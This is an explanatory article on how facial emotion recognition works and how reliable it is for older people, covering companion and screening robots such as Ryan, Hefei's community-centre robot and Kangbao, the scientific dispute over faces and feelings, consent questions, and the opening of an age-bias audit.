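# Reading emotion from the faces of older people: how reliable it is, and the privacy and consent questions it raises at home

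## How a computer reads emotion from a face, and why elder care uses it

Facial expression recognition (FER) software labels the expression in an image or video of a face as, for example, happy, sad or neutral. Emotion recognition goes further, using the face or another bodily signal such as heart rate to infer what the person feels. Some cameras, robots and phone apps for older people now do both. For example, a camera in the living room of an 82-year-old woman who lives alone might send the message "Sad today" to her daughter's phone.

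The message can be wrong in two ways. The software may have mislabelled an expression that anyone watching the same video would have called neutral. Or the woman may have looked sad, with her brows drawn together and her mouth turned down, while she was content and working on a crossword. Whether she agreed to let a camera read her face is a separate question, and the software's accuracy has no bearing on it. Much of the argument about this technique goes wrong because people mistake evidence on one of these points for evidence on another.

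### From a video frame to a message

Most systems detect the face, align it, extract features from it and classify them, in the order that *Improving Facial Emotion Recognition through Dataset Merging and Balanced Training Strategies* (2026) describes. In an example with invented numbers, the living-room camera records an image 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high, most of it furniture. A detector scans the image and returns a rectangle 140 pixels wide around the woman's face. If she were sitting with her back to the shelf, the detector would return no rectangle and the system would drop the frame.

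Next the software marks points on the face, called landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. She is leaning on the arm of her chair, so the line between her eyes slopes by 8 degrees. The program rotates the picture to level her eyes, scales it until they sit at fixed positions, and crops it to 224 by 224 pixels. According to *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026), a review of the field, alignment removes differences in head position and size so that the network can respond to the muscles of the face. A tilted head is easy to correct, but a head in profile hides half the face, so some systems fit a three-dimensional model to estimate the hidden half.

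The square goes into a neural network. For older faces this is most often a convolutional network, a stack of filters in which early layers respond to edges and later ones to larger patterns such as a downturned mouth. Training adjusts the network's weights over thousands of labelled faces until its outputs match the labels, so nobody writes a rule for sadness. For this frame, the network produces seven scores, one per category. The softmax formula then turns them into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all seven.

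| Category | Score | *e* to that power | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 2.0 | 7.39 | 45.7% |
| Neutral | 1.5 | 4.48 | 27.7% |
| Anger | 0.6 | 1.82 | 11.3% |
| Disgust | 0.1 | 1.11 | 6.8% |
| Happiness | −0.5 | 0.61 | 3.8% |
| Fear | −0.8 | 0.45 | 2.8% |
| Surprise | −1.2 | 0.30 | 1.9% |

The software labels the frame "sad". Its seven probabilities have to add up to 100 per cent, and none of the seven labels is "tired", "in pain" or "concentrating", so it gives a face showing one of those states one of the seven labels anyway.

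A single frame can catch a blink or a half-spoken word, so systems combine many frames. Suppose the camera has her face in view for two hours of the day and captures one frame a second, or 7,200 in total. The program discards 2,700 frames in which she had turned away or the light was poor. It labels the remaining 4,500 as 3,060 neutral, 810 sad and 630 something else. Sad frames make up 18 per cent, which is above the manufacturer's threshold of 15 per cent, so the program sends the daughter the message "Sad today". That message is based on 75 minutes of usable video, and she would not have received it if the threshold had been 20 per cent.

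Combining frames cancels only random errors. If the woman's mouth turns down at rest, every frame carries the same error, and combining 4,500 of them does not remove it. This matters particularly in elder care because FER tends to be less accurate on older faces than on young ones.

### Categories, muscle movements and scales

The seven labels in the example are "neutral" and the six basic emotions proposed by the American psychologist Paul Ekman: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. Most systems use these six, according to *Deep Learning-Based Facial Expression Recognition for the Elderly* (Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues, 2025), a review of 31 studies. They probably remain common partly because they are easy to put in a phone message.

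Other software outputs action units. An action unit is one visible facial muscle movement, recorded without interpreting its meaning. Ekman and his collaborator Wallace Friesen published the standard list in 1978 as the Facial Action Coding System, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Paul Ekman*, a collection of tributes, credits it with making precise measurement of expressions possible. Action unit 4 lowers the brow, 12 pulls up the corners of the lips, and 15 pulls them down. For the living-room frame, the output might be "4 and 15, both weak". Both belong to the textbook sad face, along with a raised inner brow, but whoever uses the output has to decide whether they indicate sadness.

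Coding facial muscle movements is a more modest task than naming emotions, but it is still hard outside a laboratory. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), the main critical review of the field, reports that automated coding agreed with human experts more than 90 per cent of the time on well-lit, frontal, posed faces. In a 2017 contest, 38 algorithms trained on a million images were tested on everyday photographs. Their accuracy was below 83 per cent, and they scored below 0.65 on a combined measure of missed and wrongly reported movements, which runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The contest is nine years old, and Barrett and colleagues expected the algorithms to improve.

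The remaining kind of output is a position on two scales from −1 to 1, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (low to high energy). The woman's frame might score −0.3 for valence and −0.2 for arousal, or mildly unpleasant and rather low in energy. Scales suit ordinary life better than the six categories do. In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents*, Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people how they felt before talking to a robot. Nine chose calmness and seven chose attention, neither of which is on Ekman's list. But a valence score is still a claim about what a person feels, just as the label "sad" is, while action units describe only the movements of the face.

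### Scoring the software

Overall accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is a poor measure of a system that watches for something uncommon. If 90 per cent of a person's frames are neutral, a program that labels every frame "neutral" scores 90 per cent and never detects sadness. Recall is the share of faces truly showing an expression that the system labels correctly, so this program's recall for sadness is zero. If 100 frames show a sad face and the software labels 60 of them sad, its recall for sadness is 60 per cent. A manufacturer can raise recall by lowering the alert threshold, but this also increases false alarms, which are reports of distress when there is none.

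A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Among all frames it labels "sad" at about 46 per cent, for example, roughly 46 in 100 should really show a sad face. Softmax makes the seven probabilities add up to 100 per cent but doesn't guarantee that they are well calibrated, so a network can be 90 per cent confident and right only 60 per cent of the time. Poor calibration makes any alert rule that relies on confidence less reliable.

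All of these measures need a reference label, the answer against which testers score the system. The easiest way to get one is to have an actor pose the expression. Alternatively, an observer can judge the face, or the person can report the feeling. An accuracy figure means something different in each case. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) point out in *Faking It Isn't Making It* that a posed face has no feeling behind it, so a test on posed faces cannot show that anyone, human or machine, reads emotion accurately. Four sets of mostly posed pictures supplied the faces for two-thirds of the face-perception studies they surveyed from 2000 to 2020. Some of the people in those pictures had followed muscle-by-muscle instructions that did not name an emotion.

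Posed faces also differ from spontaneous ones. *From seeing to showing* (Lee, Hwang and Kim, 2026) describes a classic experiment in which Landis provoked real reactions with music, smells and electric shocks. The reactions varied greatly from person to person, and the faces people posed without feeling any emotion were closer to the "typical" expressions.

The daughter cares about what a person reports feeling, and two experiments suggest how much this can differ from what the face shows. In the 2025 experiment *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, participants twice experienced a pedestrian crossing in front of a vehicle with a dynamic driving style. The software labelled 15 of 24 people neutral throughout. The researchers checked its output against the video and found that it had missed no visible reactions, so the labels were correct but useless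 for detecting whether people felt unsafe. They had also excluded some participants because the software did not work reliably with their glasses, downward gaze or skin tone, and the first two are common among older people sitting at home.

The robot experiment by Dragut and colleagues went worse. Participants aged 22 to 90 each held two unscripted conversations of about five minutes and afterwards named the emotion they had felt. Disgust and anger made up 62.5 per cent of the face software's labels. The software also labelled people who said they had been attentive as disgusted in 62.5 per cent of cases, apparently because they frowned or kept still while concentrating. For the emotions the network could output, its labels matched the self-reports 23.8 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent for guessing. By the paper's counts, that is about five conversations out of 21, too few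 to distinguish from luck. A language model that analysed the participants' words agreed with them 45 per cent of the time, over a longer list of emotions. The study tested one small network on 20 people, and a label for five minutes of conversation is a crude measure to compare a face with, so I would not read the 23.8 per cent as an estimate for FER in general. But a living-room camera would have many chances to mistake concentration for disgust.

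### Nothing to wear, press or answer

Developers call the technique unobtrusive, meaning that the older person has nothing to wear, press or answer. A wristband needs charging, and people often stop wearing it. A call button works only if its owner decides that something is wrong and can reach it. A mood questionnaire takes effort every day and depends on candid answers. A camera on a shelf requires none of this, and it keeps working when the person forgets it is there.

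FER is most appealing in three situations. People who live alone may go for days without anyone seeing their face. People with cognitive decline may be unable to describe a feeling, and Gaya-Morey and colleagues argue in a review that emotional expression may then be their main remaining means of communication. Carers are also scarce relative to the number of people who will need them. The same review cites projections of 265 million people aged 80 or over by the mid-2030s, more than the number of infants under one. Some developers also put FER into social robots so that the robots can respond to facial expressions as well as commands.

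The case for using FER in elder care so far rests more on argument than on results. The review covers a decade of research and finds little use of these systems in real homes or institutions, and it lists privacy among the main barriers. It calls FER "non-invasive", which is true in the medical sense that nothing enters or touches the body. But because people don't have to do anything for the system to work, they also have no natural moment to refuse.

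An emotion reader that worked would be most useful for people who cannot report their feelings, but it cannot be tested against their own reports. Trusting it therefore depends on whether faces in general show feelings dependably enough for the results to carry over to them.

### What a face shows

The message on the daughter's phone is based on the assumptions that sadness shows on the face and that a sad expression means the person feels sad. Psychologists have argued over both assumptions for more than fifty years.

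Paul Ekman made the best-known case in favour over six decades of work, recounted in the Paul Ekman Group's *The Passing of Dr. Paul Ekman* (2025). Following Darwin, he held that a few emotions evolved together with a facial signal, so people everywhere make and recognise the same faces for them. In the 1960s he photographed Fore people in Papua New Guinea as they went about their day, matched each face to the situation in the picture, and concluded that they showed the expected expressions. His theory proposes a core pattern with variations, and doesn't require every angry person to scowl. It explains the exceptions by deliberate suppression and by display rules, the norms people learn about when to show a feeling.

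His successors have relaxed the theory further. In Emotion Researcher's 2015 *Debate*, Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro accepted that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and counted voice, gaze, posture and touch as signals too. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* (2026) lists jealousy, envy and regret as emotions with no distinct facial expression, and argues that an expression evolves only where showing the emotion did more good than harm. Most FER software still uses the original six emotions.

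Large-scale evidence supports the idea that facial expressions of emotion are universal. A project led by Alan Cowen (abstract reposted by MindBlog, 2020) used neural networks to look for 16 types of expression in 6 million videos from 144 countries. Each type was associated with particular contexts, such as weddings, fireworks or sporting competitions, and 70 per cent of that pattern held across 12 world regions. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (2026) likewise finds that spontaneous expressions of happiness, sadness and fear are broadly consistent across cultures, though their intensity and frequency vary. However, the video project linked expressions to contexts without asking the people filmed how they felt.

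The 2019 review by Barrett and colleagues put that missing link at the centre. It set four tests for calling a facial configuration the expression of an emotion:

- Reliability: people in the emotional state make the face often. The review counts 70 to 90 per cent as strong evidence, 40 to 69 as moderate and 20 to 39 as weak.
- Specificity: people rarely make the face when they are in some other state.
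- Generalisability: the pattern holds across studies, situations and populations.
- Validity: independent evidence confirms that the person really is in that state.

For reliability, the review used a statistical summary of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. People made the expected face during an emotional event 22 per cent of the time on average, and from 11 to 35 per cent depending on the emotion. The correlation between the strength of the emotion and the strength of the expression averaged 0.31. Even among 55 judo fighters who had just won a match, only eight produced the smile with raised cheeks that psychologists associate with real joy, and all eight were interacting with someone at the time. Specificity was largely unknown, because most studies don't report how often the face appears without the emotion. On generalisability, when other researchers showed Ekman's photographs of the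 Fore to Trobriand Islanders, also in Papua New Guinea, the emotions the islanders chose for the faces agreed with his no more often than chance.

Researchers have mostly not measured how often people make a sad face when they are not sad, and this lack of data on specificity is a bigger problem for the living-room camera than the 22 per cent figure. Suppose the woman is sad in 10 per cent of the moments the camera samples, makes a sad face in 22 per cent of those, and the software labels every face perfectly. If she also makes that face in 5 per cent of her other moments, then out of 1,000 moments the camera catches 22 true cases and 45 false ones, and a "sad" label is right a third of the time. If she makes it in only 1 per cent of her other moments, there are 9 false cases and the label is right 71 per cent of the time. That difference separates a poor product from a fairly useful one,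 but either way the camera misses 78 of her 100 sad moments.

Barrett and colleagues concluded that the meaning of a facial movement depends heavily on context, which a 224-by-224-pixel crop of the face leaves out.

The replies dispute the interpretation of the numbers more than the numbers themselves. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, updated the summary and found an average co-occurrence of 0.13 for complete expressions and 0.23 when partial ones were included, with a correlation of 0.30. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted faces. Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. They argued that an association of that size is up to one and a half times the average effect in social psychology,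 and that it would have been larger if the summary had included studies that follow the same person over time.

Both sides have a point, because they answer different questions. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that faces and feelings are connected. But it also means that differences in one account for about 9 per cent of the differences in the other, which is very little to go on when telling a daughter how her parent felt on a particular afternoon.

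Studies that follow the same person are relevant here because a home camera does that too. *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions* (2024), a study of competitive tennis matches, found that the correlation within each player between felt and shown emotion was 0.58 after points won and 0.64 after points lost. These figures are much better, but they come from people in the middle of a contest, and someone spending an afternoon alone in an armchair has fewer occasions to show strong emotion.

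For *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), Cowen, Brooks and colleagues collected the largest recent data set, with 45,231 filmed reactions to 2,185 short videos and each viewer's account of the feeling. Average expressions predicted average feelings well, with correlations of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan, but individual reactions predicted feelings only modestly. The averages pooled different people who watched the same video, which a camera pointed at one person cannot do, however long it records. The researchers also told participants to use their faces expressively, after some in a pilot had reported holding back. The English-language group had a mean age of about 32.

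Sadness, the feeling a family would most want to hear about, seems especially hard to detect from a face. In *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences* (2025), speakers placed in an anger, sadness or joy condition reported feeling more of that emotion, but their faces showed no significant difference in anger or sadness. Only expressed joy changed. It was as high in the anger condition as in the joy condition but dropped in the sadness condition, so a fall in smiling may tell a carer more than a frown. *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which sad film clips raised reported sadness without making faces any sadder. Even professional actors working from detailed scenarios varied their expressions a great deal. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional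 states* (2021) found moderate reliability and specificity for fear, happiness and surprise, out of 13 emotion categories.

In September 2026, Lee and colleagues still described the link between face and feeling as highly contested. Some of the theoretical disagreement may arise because the two sides study different questions. Van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2023) argue in *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions* that researchers in Ekman's tradition mainly study how emotions evolved, while those in Barrett's study what causes an emotion in the moment. The narrower question for a product that reads faces is how often a particular expression on a particular person goes with a particular feeling.

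When Barrett and colleagues wrote their review, Microsoft's website described emotions such as anger and fear as universally communicated by particular facial expressions. In June 2022 Microsoft announced, in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, that it would withdraw emotion inference from Azure Face, a service that other companies build into their own products. It cited privacy and the lack of an agreed definition of "emotions", and said that the link between expression and feeling does not generalise across uses, regions and demographic groups. New customers lost access on 21 June 2022, and existing ones had to stop using it by 30 June 2023. Sixteen:Nine's *Microsoft's Azure Face AI Platform Phasing Out Emotion, Identity Measurements* quotes a statement that the company also decided to examine every AI system that claims to infer emotional states, whether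 or not it uses the face. Microsoft kept the detection of faces and facial landmarks generally available, and kept emotion inference for accessibility tools such as its Seeing AI app.

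## Companion and screening robots that read older people's faces

Microsoft withdrew its general emotion service, but developers of robots for older people have kept building in emotion recognition. Some of these robots, such as Ryan, a companion robot that researchers tested in Colorado, read a person's face to choose their next remark. Others, such as a robot at a community centre in the Chinese city of Hefei, do so to produce a report for somebody else.

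### From a face to a reply

Ryan is a companion robot with a human-looking torso, a neck that turns to follow the person, and an animated face projected from inside its head. DreamFace Technologies makes it for people in assisted or independent living, and designed it with depression and mild dementia in mind. *Artificial Emotional Intelligence in Socially Assistive Robots for Older Adults* (Abdollahi, Mahoor and colleagues, 2022) describes how a camera in the head takes ten pictures a second and a neural network classes each one as positive (+1), neutral (0) or negative (−1), rather than as one of the six basic emotions. The developers trained the network on more than 320,000 labelled faces, then adjusted it on 44,000 pictures of people over 50 until its accuracy on the training data settled at about 80 per cent. Networks usually do worse on new faces, and the developers report no test on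 any, apart from a demonstration on one 72-year-old.

The score for the face covers the last 30 frames, or three seconds. The weights fall in equal steps from 30/465 for the newest frame to 1/465 for the oldest (the whole numbers from 1 to 30 add up to 465). The most recent second supplies 55 per cent of the score, and a single misread frame can shift it by at most 0.13 on a scale from −1 to +1.

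Meanwhile other software transcribes the person's words and scores their sentiment, also from −1 to +1. The sentiment program learned from sentences in film reviews. Ryan then averages the two:

final score = 0.5 × face + 0.5 × words

In one session a 91-year-old man told Ryan "I had fun." The software scored his face at −0.37 and his words at +0.75, which averages to a mildly positive +0.19. Ryan would have classed him as unhappy from his face alone. The face matters most when the words are neutral. If he had said something that scored 0 while his face scored −0.6, the average would have been −0.3. The developers chose the equal weighting after laboratory tests and say more experiments are needed to find the best balance.

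Ryan uses the final score to choose a reply from a stock of 2,342 questions and answers on 12 topics, which people wrote in advance. For example, if Ryan has asked how playing cards makes someone feel, it responds to a negative score with "I'm sorry to hear that!" and to a neutral one with "What makes you feel this way?" If the score is positive, it remarks that the person seemed content and asks whether they prefer to play alone or with friends. Its projected face also smiles back at a smile and looks compassionate when the person's expression is negative.

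### Ten residents in Colorado

The pilot took place in autumn 2018 with ten residents of a senior-living complex in Lakewood. Their average age was 77, and all had signs of depression and suspected or diagnosed early dementia. Each had six conversations of about 15 minutes with Ryan over three weeks. Five residents began with a plain version, which kept a blank face and followed its script whatever the person's mood, and the other five began with the full version. The two groups swapped versions after three sessions.

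| Measure | Full version | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Words per answer | 4.11 | 3.71 |
| Positive expressions, group that began with the plain version | 29.7% | 25.7% |
| Positive expressions, group that began with the full version | 45.0% | 33.3% |
| Negative expressions, group that began with the plain version | 39.0% | 50.9% |
| Negative expressions, group that began with the full version | 33.7% | 38.2% |

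The difference in words is statistically significant (p = .001, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in a thousand times), but it amounts to only two extra words in every five answers. The percentages for facial expressions all favour the full version, but tests found no significant difference in facial scores (p = .446) or in the sentiment of people's words (p = .958). Residents rated Ryan highly in an exit survey, but they did so after meeting both versions, and the researchers report no significance test of whether people liked one version more. López Camuñas, Bustos and colleagues (2025) describe Ryan's improvements as not statistically significant in *Experimenting with Affective Computing Models in Video Interviews with Spanish-speaking Older Adults*, a study that includes recordings of people talking to a virtual coach. Their description is correct for faces and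 sentiment, but the difference in word count was significant.

Even the extra words are hard to attribute to face reading, because the full version of Ryan also had a moving face. One woman liked Ryan when it smiled, and another found it "kind of crummy" when it didn't. The adapted replies also include follow-up questions, which invite longer answers whether or not the robot read the person's face correctly. A cleaner experiment would keep the smile and the questions in both versions but give one of them readings from somebody else's face. If people talked just as much to that version, reading their faces would not explain the extra words.

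The residents' own mood ratings give another reason to doubt the software's readings. On a scale of 0 to 10, their median rating was 7 before a session and 9 after it, and mood improved significantly whichever version they had met. Yet the software labelled between 34 and 51 per cent of their expressions negative. Both results could be right, since a frown need not mean a bad mood, but it seems more likely that the software mistook concentration, speech movements or the resting shape of an older face for displeasure. *Remembering past emotions* (2025) warns that software can mistake folds and wrinkles for expressions, and that glasses can hide the brow and eye region. In *Everyday Beliefs About Emotion Perceptually Derived From Neutral Facial Appearance* (2020), a commercial program run on 878 neutral faces gave older faces an average score of −0.051 and young ones 0.000. That bias is too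 small to explain the Ryan figures by itself.

On a 30-point questionnaire, depression scores fell for seven of the ten residents and rose for two. The average fall across all ten was 1.9 points, but one resident's score dropped by 16, and without that person the average is 0.3. The study had no comparison group without a robot, and since everyone met both versions, the scores cannot show what the emotion features contributed. Abdollahi and colleagues call for longer studies with more people. Four of the five researchers were affiliated with DreamFace, which is common for a prototype but is another reason to want an independent trial.

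There is better evidence that people will keep using such a robot. In an earlier pilot, Abdollahi, Mollahosseini and colleagues put Ryan in the rooms of six people with moderate dementia, depression or both for four to six weeks (*A Pilot Study on Using an Intelligent Life-like Robot as a Companion*, 2017). The residents built a rapport with it and enjoyed having it there. *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia*, a 2026 review, reports an average of 198 dialogues a day over that period, with no visible decline. That version also offered games and reminders, so people had reasons to talk to it besides its reading of their faces.

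### The screening robot in Hefei

Much less is known about the Hefei robot. Xinhua's *From smart sensors to AI robots, technology transforming China's elderly care* (18 October 2026) reports that the Shulu Community Service Center introduced it to assess older people's mental health. Its cameras and AI models analyse facial expressions, eye features and small body movements. It combines these with physiological signals to generate a report on the person's mental state.

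Xinhua doesn't name the maker or the physiological signals, and it gives no accuracy figure, test population or follow-up. It also doesn't explain who receives the report or what they do next. The maker may have validated the robot without Xinhua mentioning it, but an outsider can't tell what "mental state" covers. The right check is to ask the person if the term means how they feel that afternoon, or to do a clinical interview if it means a risk of depression. A robot could pass one of these tests and fail the other.

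The same article describes a simpler system elsewhere in the city, in Luyang District, where more than 600 older people living alone have door sensors and smoke detectors. When a door has not moved for 24 hours, a community worker gets an alert, and a three-tier procedure involves family, community workers and officials. About a dozen alerts come in each day. Knocking on the door soon shows whether an alert was a false alarm, but a report of low mood has no such built-in check.

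Kangbao, a similar robot developed at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China in Chengdu, measures heart rate, blood pressure and temperature without contact while a person stands still for 30 seconds. It also identifies 13 emotional states, including tiredness and anxiety. Xinhua's *New companion robot brings emotion recognition to elderly care in China* (2026) reports its developers' claim that it recognises emotions with more than 92 per cent accuracy. The developers do not say whom they tested or what reference label they used, so the figure could describe actors posing for a camera. Trials with older users in care facilities had not yet begun in April.

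### The case for reading faces

Depression is easy to miss in old age. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2023) explain in *Facial Expressions Track Depressive Symptoms in Old Age* that depressed older people are less likely than younger ones to report low mood, and more likely to show loss of interest, physical symptoms or changes in thinking. Those with memory problems may deny feeling depressed. Clinicians therefore rely partly on what they can see, but they spend little time with each person. A robot in the room could detect a gradual change between appointments, even if nobody had complained.

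Older people have also asked for robots that respond to feelings. In *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* (2024), one man wanted a robot that would react to happy and sad feelings and ask questions so he could talk things through. A woman in the same study called the robot's existing voice "very insensitive". *Reflecting the Self* (2026) cites earlier studies in which people found robots with empathic cues more likable than neutral ones and were more willing to keep using them.

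Ryan's developers describe a scenario that illustrates both arguments. A nursing-home resident called Katie tells her robot that she is fine. Software that used only her words would accept that answer, but the robot also uses her face, which looks sad. It points out that she isn't smiling, and she admits that a joke might cheer her up.

A robot doesn't have to read faces perfectly to be useful. A carer who has time to sit with only three of forty residents this afternoon has to choose them somehow, and a hint that is better than chance would be worth having if it cost little and nobody mistook it for a diagnosis. Its usefulness depends on how much better than chance the readings are, and for which people.

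### Readings against people's own accounts

Kim, Kwak and colleagues compared the facial expressions of 59 people, recruited from psychiatric clinics and aged 72 on average, with their scores on a depression questionnaire. Software measured 17 action units while the participants copied photographs of emotional expressions and watched six short film clips. The researchers condensed these measurements into eight facial components for each task. When added to age, sex, education and cognitive ability, the components from posed expressions explained a further 20.7 per cent of the variation in depression scores, and those from spontaneous expressions 21.4 per cent.

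Adding eight measurements to a model of 59 people improves its fit even if the measurements are meaningless. With four other variables already in the model, eight columns of random numbers would on average explain 8/54, or about 15 per cent, of the remaining variation. So most of the 21 per cent could be an artefact of the small sample. Some of the rest is probably real, because three of the 16 components were individually associated with depression scores, and chance would produce about one. But the researchers did not report testing the model on new people, none of the participants had a diagnosis of major depression, and the faces people made during the sad film added only 0.3 per cent.

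Mu, Bibars and colleagues (2026) used a mixture of signals closer to the Hefei robot's in *Detecting cognitive impairment and psychological well-being among older adults*. They analysed facial expression, voice, language and a pulse estimated from slight colour changes in the skin, all taken from video calls with 39 socially isolated people aged over 75. They then used questionnaire scores to divide participants at the median into a higher and a lower group. For psychological well-being, the area under the curve was 0.72, meaning that the model would rank a random person from the higher group above one from the lower group 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For negative affect, a measure of unpleasant feelings, it was 0.74.

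That beats chance, but it would make a poor screening test. Suppose a depression screen did equally well, and scores in the depressed and non-depressed groups followed bell curves of equal width. To catch 80 per cent of depressed people, it would also have to flag about 51 per cent of everyone else. Kim, Kwak and colleagues put the rate of major depression among people over 75 at between 4.6 and 9.3 per cent. At 7 per cent, a centre that screened 1,000 people would correctly flag 56, miss 14 and wrongly flag about 470, so only about one flag in nine would be right. Mu and colleagues also found significant biases by age, sex, illness and education in their best models. The trial their recordings came from excluded anyone with severe depressive symptoms or a dementia diagnosis, two of the groups that a screening robot is supposed to help.

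A smaller Korean study did include severely depressed people. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal Affective Analysis of Facial and Vocal Expressivity*, collected 1,429 smartphone recordings from 19 people over 65 and reported 69 per cent accuracy across seven emotions. They derived the "true labels" by comparing predictions from video with predictions from text, and did not use the participants' own accounts of their mood. The 69 per cent therefore measures agreement with software-generated labels. *Machine learning in mental health promotion for older adults* (2026) mentions another group that looked for depression in fleeting facial movements and one that combined faces with language.

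Experiments with film clips suggest that software is better at detecting a change in one person than at comparing people. In *Emotion induction in young and old persons on watching movie segments* (2021), facial readings of happiness fell by 0.031 after a sad clip and readings of anger rose by 0.061. But older participants scored 0.124 higher on anger overall than young ones, about twice the effect of the clip. A system that used one threshold for everybody would respond more to age than to sadness. *Exploring effects of response biases in affect induction procedures* (2023), which did not focus on older people, found no correlation across individuals between how they said they felt and how positive their faces looked to the software. The researchers point out that earlier studies with better results had compared each participant with themselves.

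This gives Ryan an advantage over a screening robot that meets each visitor once. A companion robot could learn that a resident's mouth turns down at rest and respond only to departures from that. In the pilot, however, Ryan applied the same cut-offs of −0.1 and +0.1 to every face when deciding whether to mirror its expression.

### Whether the robots help

Companion robots seem to help some older people. *AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults* (2025), a review of nine studies, found that loneliness fell significantly in six and did not change significantly in the other three. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (2026) describes a two-month study of 60 people living alone, half of whom received an AI care robot. Their loneliness, social isolation and depression improved relative to the control group. Some groups of users of another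 robot, Hyodol, also showed improvements, but these were not statistically significant.

But these studies tested whole robots, which also provide company, novelty, a daily routine and often visits from a researcher. One of the robots that stood out in the 2025 review is Paro, a robotic pet that, according to Abdollahi and colleagues, cannot perceive emotion or speak. If a robot that cannot perceive emotion can relieve loneliness, a similar benefit from a robot that reads faces is weak evidence that the face reading helps.

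*The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (2021) came closer to isolating the effect of a single feature, though that feature was cultural adaptation rather than face reading. Care-home residents in England and Japan received a Pepper robot with software adapted to their culture, a Pepper with a more limited version, or their usual care, and 33 completed the trial. Emotional well-being improved significantly with the robot compared with usual care, but the improvement in loneliness was not significant. A trial of face reading could use the same design, or that of a study of 103 nursing-home residents described in the 2026 dementia review. In that study, researchers introduced a companion robot called Kabochan and later withdrew it. Carers' distress over residents' symptoms fell while the robot was present and returned after it was withdrawn. Leaving the robot in place and switching only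 the face reading on and off would directly test whether face reading makes a difference.

The studies that compared readings with questionnaires also did not test whether a reading improved anyone's care. Participants in the trial that supplied Mu and colleagues with their recordings did improve in cognition and emotional well-being over six months, but the intervention was half an hour of video conversation with a trained person, four times a week.

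### A remark and a record

Ryan's mistakes mostly do little harm. If it says "I'm sorry to hear that" to someone who loves cards, she can correct it in her next sentence. Being told repeatedly that you aren't smiling would become tiresome, but the person affected is there to notice the mistake and can dismiss the remark. For this use, it may be enough to show that people prefer the version that reads their faces.

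A written report goes to a clinician or relative who did not see the face and may not know that the person was squinting at a bright window. A false alarm can worry the family or lead to an unnecessary appointment or a prescription. A missed case can do more harm, because a carer who reads that a resident's mood is normal has less reason to ask about it. Before anyone relies on these reports, the robot's makers should publish the share of depressed people it misses and the share of people without depression it flags, measured against clinical interviews with people like those it will screen. No such figures have appeared for the Hefei robot or Kangbao.

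The same robot can be used for companionship or screening without any change to its camera. During the pilot, Ryan stored its facial and sentiment scores so that the researchers could analyse them. If an operator sent that log to a nurse, Ryan would become a screening device, although nobody had judged it accurate enough for that, and perhaps without the consent of the person who thought she was having a chat. Kangbao's developers intend one robot to cover a whole floor of a care home and issue alerts about health risks.

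A robot that can hold a conversation could also ask people how they feel. The short form of a standard depression questionnaire for older people has 15 yes-or-no questions, such as whether they feel that their life is empty. *Characteristic Facial Expressions During Visual Fixation in Japanese Older Adults* (2026), which looked for facial signs of cognitive impairment, used this questionnaire because depression can also alter the face. Some people will deny their symptoms whoever asks, and for them an unusual run of facial readings might be a reason for a nurse to visit sooner. It would be safer to tell the nurse only that the person's expression has changed, and to let someone who has talked to them judge whether they are depressed.

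## An audit of five models on young and older faces

Ryan's developers reported no accuracy figure for older faces that its network had not seen, which is usual in this field. Only six of the 31 studies that Gaya-Morey and colleagues reviewed looked at whether age affects accuracy. Many developers cannot check, because their pictures come without ages. *Understanding the Representation and Representativeness of Age in AI Data Sets* (2021) found that only 26 per cent of 92 face data sets include any age information. Broad age groups can also hide a problem. The *EmotioNet Challenge* (2017), a contest in labelling faces from the internet, reported no major age bias, and one entry scored about 94 per cent in all three age groups, but the oldest group was "40 and above".

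*Age Bias in Emotion Detection* (Kim, Bryant and colleagues, 2021) tested four commercial systems (Amazon Rekognition, Face++, Microsoft Face and Sighthound) on studio photographs of adults up to the age of 80, in 2019 and again in 2020. All four were most accurate on young adults and least accurate on older ones, and none averaged above 68 per cent on the older faces. Differences between men and women did not account for the gap. The researchers could not determine its cause because they had no access to the companies' code or training pictures.

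Wang (2026) took up that question in *Faces or Models?*, using the same photographs and five models that anyone can download. The study tests only whether software labels an expression correctly, and nobody asked the people in the photographs how they felt.

### The photographs and the models

The photographs come from FACES, a database from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. It holds 2,052 pictures of 171 adults: 58 aged 19 to 31, 56 aged 39 to 55, and 57 aged 69 to 80. Each person posed anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and a neutral face, twice each. *An Adult Developmental Approach to Perceived Facial Attractiveness and Distinctiveness* explains that the set leaves out surprise because people often confuse it with fear. The lighting and background are the same in every picture, which makes FACES good for comparing ages but unrepresentative of conditions at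 home.

According to *Testing the own-age bias in face recognition among younger and older adults*, the makers of the picture set recruited white people of average appearance without beards, tattoos or piercings. They provoked the real emotion first, then asked for a controlled expression, and kept the pictures that outside coders found most prototypical. Then 154 people of different ages chose which of the six expressions they saw in the pictures. Wang compared the software's score with theirs.

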